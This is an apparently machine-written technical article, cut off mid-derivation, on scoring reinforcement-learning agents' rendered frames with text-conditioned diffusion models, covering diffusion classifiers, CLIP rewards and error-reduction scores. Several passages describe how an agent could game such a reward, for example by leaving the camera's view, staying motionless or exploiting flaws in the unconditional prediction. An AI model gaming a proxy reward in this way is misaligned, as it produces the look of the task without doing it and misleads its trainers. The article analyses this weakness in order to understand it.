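# Rewards from text-conditioned diffusion models: scoring an agent's rendered frames by how well they denoise under a prompt

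## Diffusion models, prompts and rewards

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces pictures from written descriptions. It starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time until a picture remains. The same network can be used to score how well a description fits an existing picture. If someone adds noise to the picture, the network removes it differently, and often more accurately, when its input includes a fitting description. Researchers have used such scores as rewards to train simulated bodies from a single sentence. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, TADPoLe, which uses a diffusion model as its developers released it.

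In one task, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, a jointed figure in a physics simulator, to match the prompt "a person kneeling". The simulator comes with a formula that scores standing, based on how straight the spine is, and another that scores walking, but it has none for kneeling. Somebody could write one by setting heights for the knees and hips, choosing an angle for the trunk and deciding whether one knee on the ground is enough, but they would have to start again for the splits. Luo and colleagues instead had the diffusion model score a rendered picture of the figure against the prompt after every movement. The figure first learned to kneel on all fours, and by the end of training it knelt on one knee. Of 25 paid raters who watched a video of the result, 64% accepted it as a match for the prompt, against 48% for a figure trained with an older kind of score, CLIP similarity.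 That is 16 people against 12, with one video per method, so it is weak evidence that the diffusion model's score works better.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, a function from states to actions that is in practice a neural network. At each step, the policy picks an action based on the simulator's current state (for the humanoid, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints). The simulator then computes the next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward, which guides training. An episode is one run from the starting position to the end. Luo and colleagues shortened their humanoid episodes to 300 steps and trained for 2 million steps, or several thousand episodes.

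The policy's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. TADPoLe's experiments use 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and one 300 steps away for about 5%. Because the rewards add up, a policy that reaches a high-scoring pose early and holds it receives that score again at every remaining step. This suits kneeling, but a policy meant to walk could learn to hold still instead if a motionless pose scores well enough.

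A sparse reward arrives rarely, typically only on success. In Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, the simulator can check whether a door is open and give a reward only then. Until the arm happens to open the door, every attempt scores zero, so training can't favor the attempts that came closer. A dense reward arrives at every step and can distinguish a near miss from an attempt that was far off. This makes learning easier, provided the reward correctly reflects which attempt came closer.

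Rewards from pretrained image models are dense and are computed only from the simulator's rendered images. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as R(s) = VLM(l, ψ(s)), leaving out an optional context. Here s is the state, ψ(s) is the image rendered from it, and l is the text prompt. Joint speeds, contact forces and anything behind the figure affect the reward only if they show in the image. A hand-written reward formula can use data from any sensor in the simulation.

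### Adding noise and predicting it

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling pictures. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, one takes an image x and a sample of Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

xₜ = αₜx + σₜε, where αₜ² + σₜ² = 1.

Here t is the noise level (not a step of the simulation), and it runs up to 1000. As t grows, α shrinks and σ grows. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the noise-schedule constants for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, which determine α and σ at each level. At level 100, α is about 0.95 and σ about 0.32, so the picture is grainy but clear. At level 500, α is about 0.53 and σ about 0.85. At level 1000, the result is almost pure noise, with about 7% of the picture's amplitude left.

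The network receives xₜ and t, and its output ε̂(xₜ, t) is an estimate of the noise that went in. This estimate is the noise prediction. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small, averaged over images, noise levels and noise samples:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖².

The denoising error is the squared distance inside the average, for one image and one noise sample. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image, because we can solve the mixing formula for the image given xₜ and ε̂, which gives x̂ = (xₜ − σₜε̂)/αₜ. At high noise levels, many different images could have produced the same xₜ, and the network minimizes the squared loss by predicting the average of the noise samples that fit.

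A low denoising error is related to, but not the same as, a high probability of the image. A strict bound on the probability gives each noise level its own weight, and Ho and colleagues got better pictures by dropping the weights. On a standard set of small images, this lowered FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17, though the weighted loss was better for estimating probabilities. They also found that most of the information in their models' exact encoding of an image described details too fine to see. So a score that averages denoising errors can measure texture or content, depending on which noise levels it includes and how it weights them.

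Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, removed part of that fine detail before diffusion starts. They first train an encoder that shrinks an image to a smaller array, the latent, and a decoder that turns latents back into images. All noising and denoising then happens on latents. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four channels, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, or 786,432 numbers, becomes 16,384 numbers. Scoring a rendered frame uses only the encoder. The denoising error is then a distance between latents, and a hand that covers 16 by 16 pixels in the frame occupies four cells of the latent. CompVis warns that the compression is lossy, which may matter when a prompt specifies where the hands are.

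Some later models train on a different target. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, which describes the model family that TADPoLe draws on, mentions a "v-objective", in which the target is a mixture of noise and image. Others use flow matching, where the network predicts a direction from noise to image. Zheng and Lan (2026), in *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective*, show how to convert these formulations into one another, and the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats them as versions of one framework. We can therefore convert the outputs of these models into noise predictions too.

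### One network, two predictions

The network also takes the prompt as an input. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. In a cross-attention layer, the network computes a weight for every vector at each cell of the latent and passes the weighted mixture to that cell. Rombach and colleagues put these layers at several depths of the network. The noise prediction becomes ε̂(xₜ, t, y), where y is the prompt, and the form of the loss does not change.

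In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) train a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition. With some fixed probability, they replace the condition of a training example with an empty one, so the network has to predict the noise from the noisy image alone. CompVis did this with 10% of the prompts for two of its Stable Diffusion checkpoints. After training, running the network on a noisy image with the prompt gives the conditional prediction, and running it on the same image with an empty string gives the unconditional one.

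The difference between them has an exact meaning when the network is ideal. Let p(xₜ) be the probability density of noisy images at level t. If the clean image x were known, the density of xₜ would be a Gaussian centred on αx, and the gradient of its logarithm with respect to xₜ would be −(xₜ − αx)/σ², which equals −ε/σ. The clean image is unknown, so one averages over all the images that could have produced xₜ, and that average is what the ideal network outputs. This gives

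ε̂(xₜ) = −σ ∇ log p(xₜ).

The same reasoning, restricted to images that go with the prompt y, gives

ε̂(xₜ, y) = −σ ∇ log p(xₜ | y).

Now subtract the first from the second. By Bayes' rule, log p(xₜ | y) − log p(xₜ) equals log p(y | xₜ) − log p(y), and the last term does not depend on the image, so its gradient is zero. What remains is

ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε̂(xₜ) = −σ ∇ log p(y | xₜ).

The difference between the two predictions lies along the direction in which a small change to the noisy image changes the probability of the prompt fastest. The minus sign appears because a sampler subtracts predicted noise. Two runs of the generator therefore give the gradient of a classifier for p(y | xₜ) without anyone having to train one.

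Image generation relies on this. Classifier-free guidance replaces the conditional prediction with

(1 + w) ε̂(xₜ, y) − w ε̂(xₜ),

which is the conditional prediction plus w times the difference. A larger w pushes the picture harder towards the prompt, at the price of variety among the pictures. Before this, guidance needed a separate classifier trained on noisy images.

A long difference vector means that the probability of the prompt would change quickly if the image changed, but the probability itself may still be low. The gradient would be zero for an image at the peak of p(y | xₜ), and also for an image in a flat region far from anything the prompt describes. Anyone who wants to use the vector's length as a reward would therefore need to test by experiment whether it tracks how well the image fits the prompt.

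Ho and Salimans note that the identity holds for exact gradients, but a trained network's output need not be the gradient of any function, so the difference between two of its predictions need not correspond to any classifier. They also point out that classifiers obtained by inverting a generative model often do worse than classifiers trained for the purpose, and that the guarantees no longer hold when the generative model is imperfect, as it always is here. A simulator's renderings add to the difficulty because they look unlike most of the photographs and drawings such a model was trained on.

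### CLIP similarity

The usual point of comparison is CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes this pair of OpenAI networks, trained on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. One network turns an image into a vector (an embedding), and the other does the same for a text. Training raises the cosine of the angle between the vectors of each true pair in a batch and lowers it for all the false pairings. CLIP similarity is that cosine for a given picture and sentence. It requires no noise or second run and is the same every time, whereas a denoising score varies with the noise sample.

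Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP similarity directly as a reward, a method they call VLM-RM. Their tasks also included kneeling. With the largest public CLIP model, their humanoid succeeded in all 100 trajectories that a human evaluator checked, but it never succeeded with three smaller models. The look of the simulation mattered almost as much. The success rate was 36% with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% once the camera position was improved as well. Luo and colleagues got their 48% approval with the same large CLIP model, but they used a different simulated body, learning algorithm, prompt wording and way of judging, so the two figures do not contradict each other. They suggest that the success of such a reward depends on the whole set-up, not only on the scoring model.

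### What the agent is paid for

Both kinds of score compare a picture with a sentence, but a picture may show only part of what the writer of the sentence wanted. The gap is small for kneeling, because it is a pose that one frame can display. Even then, the score might rise because the figure looks more like a person, whether or not it is kneeling. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could remain stationary for some prompts, since the reward may reflect the noun and not the rest of the phrase. Walking is harder to score, because a single frame shows no speed and often no direction. For a robot arm at a door, a frame in which the gripper rests on the handle may look much like "opening a door" while the attempt still fails the simulator's own check.

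These distinctions are harder to preserve when training an agent than when labelling pictures. An image classifier is given photographs that people took, but a policy spends thousands of episodes moving towards whatever frames score highest, including frames that score highly for the wrong reason. Rocamonde and colleagues expect the risk of a misdirected reward to grow with the complexity of the task, and they recommend independent monitoring of agents trained this way. When an agent maximises such a score, does it acquire the look of the thing described, the pose, the motion, or the finished task? Diffusion classifiers, which label an image with whichever prompt gives the lowest denoising error, provide part of the answer without involving an agent.

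## Classifying an image by its denoising error

A diffusion classifier chooses from a fixed list of prompts by comparing their average denoising errors. It is zero-shot, meaning it uses a pretrained diffusion model and needs no labelled examples or further training. Two groups developed it at about the same time: Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*.

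### From Bayes' rule to a rule for choosing prompts

Let x be the image and y₁ to yₙ the prompts. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each prompt:

p(yᵢ | x) = p(x | yᵢ) p(yᵢ) / Σⱼ p(x | yⱼ) p(yⱼ).

The prior p(yᵢ) is the probability of the prompt before seeing the image. Both groups set all the priors to 1/n, so they cancel. The most probable prompt is then the one with the highest likelihood p(x | y), or equivalently the highest log p(x | y).

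A diffusion model does not output this likelihood. It defines the probability of an image through a chain of a thousand denoising steps, and the exact value is an integral over every chain of noisy images x₁, …, x_T that could end in x. The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, an average over chains that we can sample by adding noise to x. If q stands for this noising process, then

log p(x | y) ≥ E_q [log p(x, x₁, …, x_T | y) − log q(x₁, …, x_T | x)].

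The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. At each step, the right-hand side compares two Gaussian distributions for the slightly cleaner image, one from the noising process and one from the network. When the two have the same variance, the mismatch depends only on the squared distance between their means, which is proportional to the denoising error. Apart from a term for the last step to the clean image, which Li and colleagues drop because it is typically small, the bound becomes

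L(x, y) = C − Σₜ wₜ E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖²,

where C is the same for every prompt and wₜ is a weight for noise level t. Li and colleagues then set every weight to 1, as in the training of most diffusion models, and arrive at the rule

ŷ = arg min over y of E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖²,

with the average taken over noise levels and noise samples.

With Stable Diffusion, the procedure for one image is as follows.

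1. Resize and crop the image to 512 by 512 pixels and encode it as a latent.
2. Draw a noise level t between 1 and 1000 and a noise sample ε, and mix them with the latent to get xₜ.
3. Run the network on xₜ once for every prompt, and record the squared distance between each noise prediction and ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new draws.
5. Average the errors for each prompt and choose the prompt with the lowest average.

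### Why every prompt needs the same noise

The third step uses the same noisy latent for every prompt because a picture's denoising error varies widely between noise samples. Li and colleagues plotted the error for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, under the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" (another white breed). The difference between the two prompts' errors varied much less across noise samples than the errors themselves. They write that with separate noise samples for each prompt, even thousands of samples are too few to tell classes apart reliably.

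The invented denoising errors below show why. Suppose the picture is of a kneeling figure. Each row is one draw of a noise level and a noise sample.

| Draw | "a person kneeling" | "a person sitting" | "a person standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.316 | 0.322 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 0.421 | 0.429 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Average | 0.370 | 0.375 | 0.380 |

The error for kneeling ranges from 0.229 to 0.520 across draws, a spread nearly sixty times the average gap of 0.005 between kneeling and sitting. Still, kneeling has the lowest error in every row, so any one of these draws gives the right answer if all three prompts share it. If each prompt had its own draw, with draw 2 for kneeling, draw 4 for sitting and draw 1 for standing, the errors would be 0.520, 0.231 and 0.322, and the classifier would choose sitting.

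For two errors A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is zero with separate draws, so the two variances add. Shared draws make A and B rise and fall together, and the covariance term then cancels almost all of the variance. In the table, the kneeling error has a standard deviation of about 0.13, but the difference between the sitting and kneeling errors has one below 0.003. Measuring the gap of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.0025 would take about 5,200 separate draws per prompt, or two shared ones.

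Real errors are less regular than these. When Clark and Jaini classified the small photographs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, sharing the noise cut the number of samples they needed by a factor of roughly 100.

### Li and colleagues: Stable Diffusion against CLIP

Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0, with the prompts that CLIP's developers had written for each test set. To save time, they dropped unlikely prompts early. For photographs of pets, they scored every breed 25 times, kept the five breeds with the lowest average error, and scored those another 225 times each. Each image took 18 seconds on one graphics card. For ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition with 1,000 classes, they cut the list in stages to 500, 50, 10 and finally one. This still took 100,000 network runs and about 1,000 seconds per image, so they tested only 2,000 images.

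They compared the results with those of a small CLIP model and a much larger model from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The figures are percentages of images labeled correctly.

| Test set | Diffusion classifier | CLIP (ResNet-50) | OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| ObjectNet | 43.4 | 40.0 | 69.2 |
| Pets | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| Flowers | 66.3 | 65.9 | 79.9 |
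| Aircraft | 26.4 | 19.3 | 42.3 |
| Food | 77.7 | 81.1 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 75.6 | 97.3 |
| STL-10 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 98.3 |

The diffusion classifier beat the small CLIP model on seven of the eight test sets and lost to the large one on all eight. Its win on Flowers depends on using the sum of absolute errors, which the derivation doesn't support. With the squared error, its accuracy on Flowers is 62.2%, below the small CLIP model's 65.9%. Li and colleagues chose between the two error measures for each test set, and knowing which works better requires labelled images. They describe the success of the absolute error as puzzling.

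These models also differ in their training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of scoring by denoising. A second experiment by Li and colleagues came closer. It compared DiT, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet and conditioned on class numbers instead of prompts, with ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. DiT labelled 79.1% of images correctly and the ordinary classifiers between 70.3% and 81.2%, so scoring by denoising was competitive when the training images were the same.

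A diffusion classifier has trouble separating classes that its generator draws alike. Stable Diffusion produced very similar pictures of Birman and Ragdoll cats, and accuracy on those two breeds was 45%. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 175 pictures of the two breeds, accuracy rose to 85%. A prompt describing an unfamiliar pose may therefore fail as a reward simply because the model cannot draw that pose.

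### Clark and Jaini: noise levels, shape and texture

Clark and Jaini tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagen, a Google model that works on pixels instead of latents. Imagen generates a 64 by 64 pixel image and enlarges it with two more networks, but only the first network classified images well. The second reached 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Its input includes the small image, which already determines most of what the larger one should look like, so changing the prompt hardly changes the prediction.

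After at least 20 shared draws, they used a statistical test to drop the prompt for any class whose errors were significantly higher than those of the current leader, which reduced computation by another factor of 8 to 10. On ImageNet, Imagen reached 62.7% accuracy and Stable Diffusion 61.9%. The largest public CLIP model reached 75.1%, or 63.4% when its images had also been shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking reduced Stable Diffusion's accuracy more, to 34.6% at that size and 15.5% at 32 by 32. The objects in the photographs were the same, so the look of an image can affect the score as much as its content does.

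Their main change to the method was a weighting of noise levels. They measured the error in the predicted clean image instead of the predicted noise, and the two are related by

‖x − x̂‖² = (σₜ² / αₜ²) ‖ε − ε̂‖².

They multiplied the image error by exp(−7t), where t runs from 0 to 1 (their appendix has −6t). They chose this function by hand to resemble weights fitted to labelled CIFAR-100 images, then used it on the other test sets. With Stable Diffusion's constants, this weights the denoising error by about 0.06 at level 100, 0.08 at level 500 and 0.2 at level 1000, so noisier levels count for more than under uniform weights.

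Clark and Jaini also tested whether the classifier relies on shape or texture. They used the Cue-Conflict set, which contains images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant and counts the shape as the correct answer. Imagen was correct on 84.4% of the images, Stable Diffusion on 72.5% and CLIP on 51.6%. Clark and Jaini suggest that denoising itself removes the bias towards texture, though they did not test this separately. The results are encouraging for scoring simulated bodies, whose surfaces look little like skin or clothing, but the test covers only differences between kinds of object, not differences in pose such as kneeling and standing.

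The two groups' results for the same model don't always agree. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li and colleagues report 87.4% on Pets and 59.2% on ImageNet, while Clark and Jaini report 72.5% and 61.9%. Clark and Jaini attribute Li and colleagues' slightly worse results to simpler pruning and the lack of weighting. That could explain the ImageNet difference, but on Pets Li and colleagues' result is 15 points higher. The groups used different error measures, weights and subsets of images, and neither isolated the cause.

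### Is the score a likelihood?

The gap between log p(x | y) and the bound is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Here it compares the distribution of chains of noisy images that the noising process makes from x with the model's distribution over chains that end in x. The gap is never negative, but it can differ between prompts, so the classifier can pick the prompt with the lower likelihood. Suppose the log-likelihood is −100 under prompt A and −103 under prompt B, and the gaps are 8 and 2. The bounds are then −108 and −105, and the classifier picks B. The gap would vanish for an ideal network with very small noise steps, but neither group measured it for a trained network.

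Later work still uses a bound in place of the likelihood. *GUDA* (2026), which traces generated images to groups of training images, uses the conditional bound as a surrogate for the log-likelihood. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the denoising score as an approximation based on a reweighted bound.

The choice of weights takes the score further from the likelihood. In the standard version of the bound, the weight of level t is close to βₜ / (2σₜ²), where βₜ is the variance of the noise added at that step. With Stable Diffusion's constants, this is about 0.05 at level 10 and 0.003 at level 500, so level 10 counts roughly 15 times as much. At level 10 the image is almost clean, and the error is mostly in fine detail. Uniform weights remove this emphasis on low noise levels, and Clark and Jaini's weights reverse it.

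If the method worked because it estimates the likelihood, the likelihood's own weights should classify best. They did not in either study. With DiT at its higher resolution, Li and colleagues got 74.0% with the bound's weights and 79.1% with uniform ones. Clark and Jaini compared four weightings on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object:

| Weights | Imagen | Stable Diffusion |
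|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the denoising error | 56.1 | 71.4 |
| From the likelihood bound | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Chosen by hand | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| Fitted to labelled images | 70.2 | 73.1 |

Here the bound's weights beat uniform weights, the opposite of the result with DiT, but the hand-chosen weights beat both. Clark and Jaini justify their weights by citing Kingma and Gao, who showed that certain weightings still give a likelihood bound, though for altered copies of the data. Under this interpretation, the score estimates how likely noisy versions of the image are, which would explain why fine detail matters less.

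The denoising error is safer to treat as a score supported by experiments than as an estimate of log p(x | y). Exponentiating the negative errors and normalizing gives probabilities, but Clark and Jaini found that these were poor guides to how often the classifier was right. The number of network runs needed to eliminate the other classes was a better guide. The errors can therefore rank prompts usefully even when the size of the difference between two errors has no reliable meaning.

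### Speed and accuracy since 2023

Much of the later work tries to make classification faster. *Just Leaf It* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2024) arranges the ImageNet classes in a tree, so that it can reject "animal" without scoring every species. This saved up to about 60% of the time at similar accuracy. With milder pruning and about the same running time as before, accuracy rose only from 64.90% to 65.16%. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) claims a much larger speedup, from 1,133 seconds per ImageNet image to 0.03, with accuracy up from 61.40% to 71.44%. It replaces the comparison of denoising errors with a classifier based on Gaussian distributions, so its results are not evidence about the denoising error.

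Reducing the network's computation can lower classification accuracy even when the generated images still look good. In *BiGain*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) merged similar parts of the image inside Stable Diffusion 2.0 to save computation. A standard merging method that saved about 10% lowered accuracy on Pets by 8.1 points from 81.0%, while their own version, which spares edges and textures, lowered it by 2.7 points. They attribute the difference to fine structures that are necessary for recognition but not for a good-looking image.

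Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, found that when each prediction uses a single random noise sample, changing the sample can change the predicted label, even though all the prompts share it. Sharing the sample removes the variation that the prompts have in common, but each sample also hides different parts of the picture, and some hide parts that have nothing to do with the label. Averaging five samples at noise level 500 gave 25.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with the 61.4% that Li and colleagues reached with an average of 100 runs per class across many levels.

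Wang and Chen then optimized the noise, using 16 labelled images per class. One optimized noise sample gave 29.1% accuracy in about a quarter of the total computing time. The noise moved towards coarse patterns for CIFAR-10, where overall shape separates the classes, and towards fine patterns for a set of textures. Because it needs labelled images, the method is no longer zero-shot. Noise optimized for one dataset can also lower accuracy on another. Noise fitted to ImageNet reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 63.3%, although it raised the average over eight other datasets by 2.9 points.

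The choice of noise levels also remains open. Li and colleagues found that level 500 was the best single level on Pets, but that levels spread evenly over the range did better as the number of samples grew. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) limits the average to a window of levels specific to each class and tries weights that favour the noisier levels. Choosing a level for a reward is a separate problem, because an agent's frames may differ only in pose.

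The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (August 2026) still lists heavy computation as a drawback, because every candidate class needs several network runs. Diffusion classifiers also remain less accurate than strong CLIP-type models in many tests. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares Stable Diffusion 2, run at 50 noise levels per prompt without pruning, to the OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. On seven tests of naming a property of a single object, the diffusion classifier scored lower than OpenCLIP on four, the same on two and higher on one. It scored 81% for shape, against 98% for OpenCLIP, so the resistance to misleading textures that Clark and Jaini found does not make it better at recognizing shape in general.

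## Scoring different images against one prompt

A diffusion classifier keeps the image fixed and compares prompts. A reward keeps the prompt fixed, because "a person kneeling" stays the same throughout training, and it has to rank the frames that the agent produces. Bayes' rule in logarithms covers both jobs:

log p(y | x) = log p(x | y) − log p(x) + log p(y).

A classifier can ignore log p(x) because it compares prompts for a single image, and log p(x) is the same under all of them. When different frames are scored against one prompt, log p(y) is constant but log p(x) changes from frame to frame. The conditional denoising error is a proxy only for −log p(x | y), so an agent rewarded for lowering this error can succeed by producing frames that are likely under any prompt.

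### Plain pictures are easy to denoise

Faint noise is easier to identify in a picture of an evenly grey wall, where every speckle is noise, than in a picture of gravel, where some speckles belong to the picture. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers, which are visually simpler. Although the model had never seen house numbers, they had a lower average denoising loss than new photographs of animals and vehicles at every noise level. When a model trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits, which are also simpler, the digits had the lower loss only at low noise levels.

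Older kinds of image generator have the same bias. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images always received the highest likelihoods. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias for rectified flow, the type of model behind Stable Diffusion 3.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, blurred photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised their likelihood under a diffusion model trained on faces. Across 1,344 sharp and blurred images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the file became after compression. Much of that correlation probably comes from the blurring, since the set contained seven degrees of sharpness. They also searched for the images with the highest likelihood under the model and found blank images, blurry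 images and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons.

A simulated agent could make its picture simpler in several ways, such as leaving the camera's view or lying flat so that it covers less of the frame. The errors below are invented to illustrate how large the incentive to do this might be.

| Frame | Error without a prompt | Error with "a person kneeling" | Error reduction |
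|---|---|---|---|
| Figure kneeling | 0.382 | 0.370 | 0.012 |
| Figure standing | 0.379 | 0.377 | 0.002 |
| Empty floor | 0.121 | 0.122 | −0.001 |

The conditional error falls by 0.007 when a standing figure kneels and by 0.255, about 36 times as much, when the figure leaves the picture.

### Subtracting the unconditional error

The last column of the table removes this incentive by measuring how much the prompt helps. At noise level t, the error reduction is

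Δₜ(x, y) = E [‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖²],

where both predictions use the same noisy image and the average is over noise samples. An empty floor is easy to denoise with or without the prompt, so its low error cancels. The kneeling frame now comes first and the empty floor last.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, give the exact meaning of this quantity for an ideal network. Let λ = log(αₜ²/σₜ²), the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Then

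log p(x | y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ Δ(x, y) dλ,

with the integral running over all noise levels. The left side is the pointwise mutual information between the image and the prompt.

In outline, the argument starts from pure noise, where noisy versions of x have the same distribution as noisy images in general, and gradually lowers the noise level. As the signal-to-noise ratio γ = αₜ²/σₜ² grows, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions grows at the rate ½ E‖x − x̂‖² per unit of γ, where x̂ is the network's estimate of the clean image. The same formula applies when noisy versions of x are compared with noisy images that match the prompt, but x̂ then comes from the conditional prediction. The first divergence minus the second equals the average of log p(xₜ | y) − log p(xₜ), which becomes log p(x | y) − log p(x) as the noise vanishes. Since ‖ε − ε̂‖² = γ‖x − x̂‖², changing the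 variable from γ to λ gives the formula.

For a fixed prompt, the pointwise mutual information is log p(y | x) minus the constant log p(y), so it ranks images in the same order as p(y | x), as a reward should. If one picture in a hundred fits the prompt and a given frame has a 50% chance of fitting it, the pointwise mutual information is log 50, or about 3.9. It is negative for a frame that fits the prompt less well than the average picture. Its average over matching pairs of images and prompts can't be negative, and *MMG* (2025) describes this average as half the area between the unconditional and conditional error curves.

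In practice, the score departs from the formula partly because an unweighted average treats Stable Diffusion's 1,000 noise levels equally, although they are unevenly spaced in λ. The 100 cleanest levels cover about 40% of the range of λ but get only 10% of the weight. The trained network is also imperfect. Kong and colleagues point out that the errors in its conditional and unconditional predictions enter with opposite signs, so its estimate can be too high or too low. An agent could exploit this by finding frames on which the unconditional prediction is unusually poor.

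### Finding the picture for a caption

Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, met the problem when they used Stable Diffusion 2.1 for image retrieval, the task of choosing which of several pictures a caption describes. They first chose the picture with the lowest conditional error, and the results were close to guessing. In one of their examples, the wrong photograph had the lower error because it was easier to denoise, but the caption reduced the error more for the right one.

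Their method, Diffusion-ITM (for image-text matching), chooses the image with the largest error reduction. The table compares the two rules with CLIP similarity from an OpenCLIP model. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Guessing | Lowest error | Largest error reduction | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | 10 | 11.1 | 61.5 | 79.9 |
| SVO, different subject | 50 | 55.0 | 80.5 | 90.7 |
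| SVO, different verb | 50 | 50.6 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
| SVO, different object | 50 | 48.7 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| ImageCoDe, static images | 10 | 8.9 | 42.5 | 69.8 |
| ImageCoDe, video frames | 10 | 9.0 | 21.1 | 26.0 |
| Winoground | 25 | 0.25 | 10.2 | 11.25 |

Flickr30K contains photographs of everyday scenes, and Krojer and colleagues used the ten images that a CLIP model ranked most similar as candidates. The images in each SVO pair differ in one part of the sentence. One pair shows a person standing at a window and a person sitting at a window, and a reward for kneeling depends on a similar distinction. ImageCoDe uses sets of ten very similar pictures, and accuracy was much lower when the pictures were frames of a video. Consecutive frames from a simulator may be just as alike.

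Winoground provides the clearest evidence that the raw error depends mostly on the image. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and it counts as correct only if the matching image scores better under each caption. Random guessing would get a quarter of the items right. The raw error got one of 400 right, presumably because the image that was easier to denoise had the lower error under both captions. Using the error reduction raised this to 10.2%, still worse than guessing. Subtracting the unconditional error may therefore not remove all of the image's own influence, though OpenCLIP also did worse than guessing.

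These results used 250 draws of noise level and noise sample for each picture and caption. With ten draws, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.1% on Flickr30K and from 77.3% to 71.2% on the SVO verbs. The number of draws needed per frame matters for a reward because it has to score every frame of a long training run.

Subtracting the unconditional error doesn't affect classification. For a single image, the same unconditional error is subtracted from every prompt's error, so the prompts rank as they did in Li and colleagues' method. When choosing captions, Krojer and colleagues also tried correcting for the caption instead of the image, by subtracting the error for a plain grey image under each caption, and accuracy dropped significantly.

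A newer image generator does not necessarily score images better. Stable Diffusion XL did worse than version 2.1 on all but three of the tests in GDBench, Krojer and colleagues' benchmark of matching tasks and social bias, and more often gave its top two candidates the same score. Krojer and colleagues could not explain this. Later research has mostly returned to comparing prompts. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks, but mainly measured whether the model chose the right prompt for a given image. There is much less evidence about ranking images under one prompt.

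### From error reduction to squared distance

Kong and colleagues also estimate the mutual information from the squared distance between the conditional and unconditional predictions. This does not involve the true noise at all, so it isn't obvious that it should measure the same thing. To see why it does, let

a = ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y) and b = ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε̂(xₜ, t).

Here a is the error that remains with the prompt, and b is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction. The error without the prompt is a + b, so for any network, image and prompt,

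‖a + b‖² − ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² + 2 a·b.

The left side is the error reduction for one noise sample, and ‖b‖² is the squared distance between the predictions. The two have the same average if the cross term a·b averages to zero.

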